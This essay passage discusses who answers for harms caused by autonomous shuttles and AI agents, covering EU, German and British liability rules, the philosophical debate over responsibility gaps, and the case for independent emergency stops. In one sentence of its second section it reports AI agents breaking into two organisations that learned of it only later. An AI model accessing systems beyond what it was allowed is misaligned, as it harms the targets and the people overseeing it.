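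Companies that break the AI Act's high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Each country decides whether to fine public bodies such as the town. None of that money would go to the pedestrian, who would have to seek compensation under national law or the EU's revised product liability rules. Those rules expressly treat software as a product and make it easier to prove a defect when a system is very complicated. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put them into national law.

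### Does naming someone close the responsibility gap?

The usual argument for naming one party is that victims then know whom to pursue, the named party has a reason to prevent harm, and nobody can blame the machine alone.

In Germany, the pedestrian needs only the shuttle's number plate to find its insurer. She doesn't have to work out which of several companies wrote the faulty code, or wait for a jury to divide the fault, before she receives anything. But a public register doesn't help victims who don't know they have been harmed, like the two organisations that learned of the break-ins by Anthropic's agents only when the company told them.

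The argument about the machine goes back to *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), a paper by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. Matthias reasoned that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and change it. The maker of an ordinary machine can usually do both. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so its maker and operator may both be unable to predict what it will do. It would then be unfair to blame either of them, and there would be no point in blaming the machine. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007).

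Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that learning machines do not create a responsibility gap by themselves. Whether one appears depends on how people assign responsibility. A society can decide that any company that chooses to release a machine it can't fully predict must answer for the results.

Johnson's reply works well for the duties to compensate and to explain. A manufacturer may be unable to foresee a particular wrong turn, but it knows some will happen, and it can test the vehicle, limit where it drives and take it off the road. That control is enough to make a duty to compensate fair. It doesn't make the manufacturer guilty, and if the manufacturer took every reasonable care, perhaps nobody is guilty.

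Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) distinguishes four gaps. There may be no one to blame, no one to explain what happened, no one who answers to the public, or no one who takes responsibility for preventing harm. The British Act mostly addresses the last two. German strict liability guarantees that someone must pay for the harm, but not that anyone will explain it.

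Some people will still want to see someone punished. John Danaher warned in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that this wish may lead them to blame a scapegoat. The supervisor in Germany is an obvious candidate, since German criminal law applies only to individuals, although the authorities can fine companies. Good records of her commands are probably her best protection.

Matthias's argument also applies less often than discussion of learning machines suggests. When a shuttle ignores a stop command because of an ordinary programming mistake, people wrote and approved the faulty code. The difficulty is then working out which of them was responsible, known as the problem of many hands, and naming one company is a practical way to make someone inside it find out.

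### When the named party can't prevent the harm or pay for it

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm only if the company can do something about it and expects to bear the cost. Suppose a repair costs $c$ and reduces the chance of an accident by $\Delta p$. If the accident would cause a loss $L$ and the company expects to bear a share $s$ of it, the repair saves the company money when

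$$c<\Delta p\times s\times L.$$

Suppose repairing a fault costs €1 million and cuts the chance of a €20 million accident by 10 percentage points. A manufacturer that would bear the whole loss saves €2 million on average, so the repair is worth making financially. If it expects to bear only a quarter of the loss, it saves €0.5 million on average and is better off leaving the fault alone. The manufacturer could expect to bear only a quarter because it has just €5 million to lose, or because the law makes someone else pay first and that party recovers the money from it only one time in four.

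In Germany, the keeper's insurer pays the victim but can't repair the software, and it then has to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages found that such claims often fail because software faults are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to system data. The keeper has some influence because it can refuse to buy that manufacturer's shuttles again. The Deutscher Bundestag assumed in its 2021 bill that private people would not be keepers in the foreseeable future. This matters because a transport company can negotiate over software repairs and data in a way that a family with one car can't.

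If insurers could recover the full loss from manufacturers whenever the software caused it, manufacturers would have a financial reason to repair the software, which they are able to do. The revised EU product rules should help insurers recover these losses, and so would a right to see the same records as the manufacturer.

Compulsory insurance covers cases where the named party is too poor to pay. It can also make companies less careful, because a company that pays the same premium whether or not it repairs a fault saves nothing by repairing it. Insurers can counter this by charging more for riskier vehicles, but they need data to do so. Insurance also has limits. If a German shuttle injured five pedestrians and each needed €3 million, the keeper's strict liability would stop at €10 million, and the pedestrians would have to prove fault or a defective product to get the remaining €5 million.

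Suppliers can also avoid public scrutiny when another company's name is on the register. In the shuttle case, the supplier that wrote the faulty software is not in the table. The British insurer can claim the money back from anyone else who is liable, but if the two companies settle privately, the public learns nothing about the fault.

Britain's accident inspectors can demand information from any person, including a supplier, but they are not allowed to assign blame. The regulator's powers to demand information and impose fines apply only to the self-driving entity and the operator. Britain could let the regulator follow the inspectors' findings up the supply chain. It could also refuse to authorise a vehicle unless the self-driving entity's contracts entitle it to the suppliers' test results and to have faults corrected, so that the entity's powers match its duties.

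### One company to answer, more than one way to stop

A manufacturer can be solely responsible to the regulator for a shuttle that has two independent ways to stop, so naming one party to answer doesn't mean that one mechanism should control the vehicle. In the hypothetical, a separate circuit that applied the brakes without the driving software might have saved the pedestrian's leg. The manufacturer would have been just as accountable, because it would have had to show that both the software and the circuit worked.

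A law that makes one company answer for everything its vehicles do can easily, by accident, concentrate control in that company too. The company may have to pay for a mistake by anyone else who uses the controls, so it has a reason to keep them all to itself. A fire crew might then be unable to move a blocked shuttle without the company's help. Lawmakers can prevent this by requiring a stop that emergency crews can use and protecting the crews from liability if they use it reasonably.

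The AI Act deliberately spreads control over biometric matches by requiring two people to agree before anyone acts on one, but the deployer still answers for what they do. One person should be enough to issue a stop command or switch off an AI agent. Whether one person or two must act, the company should have to explain who could have acted, what information they had and whether their controls worked.
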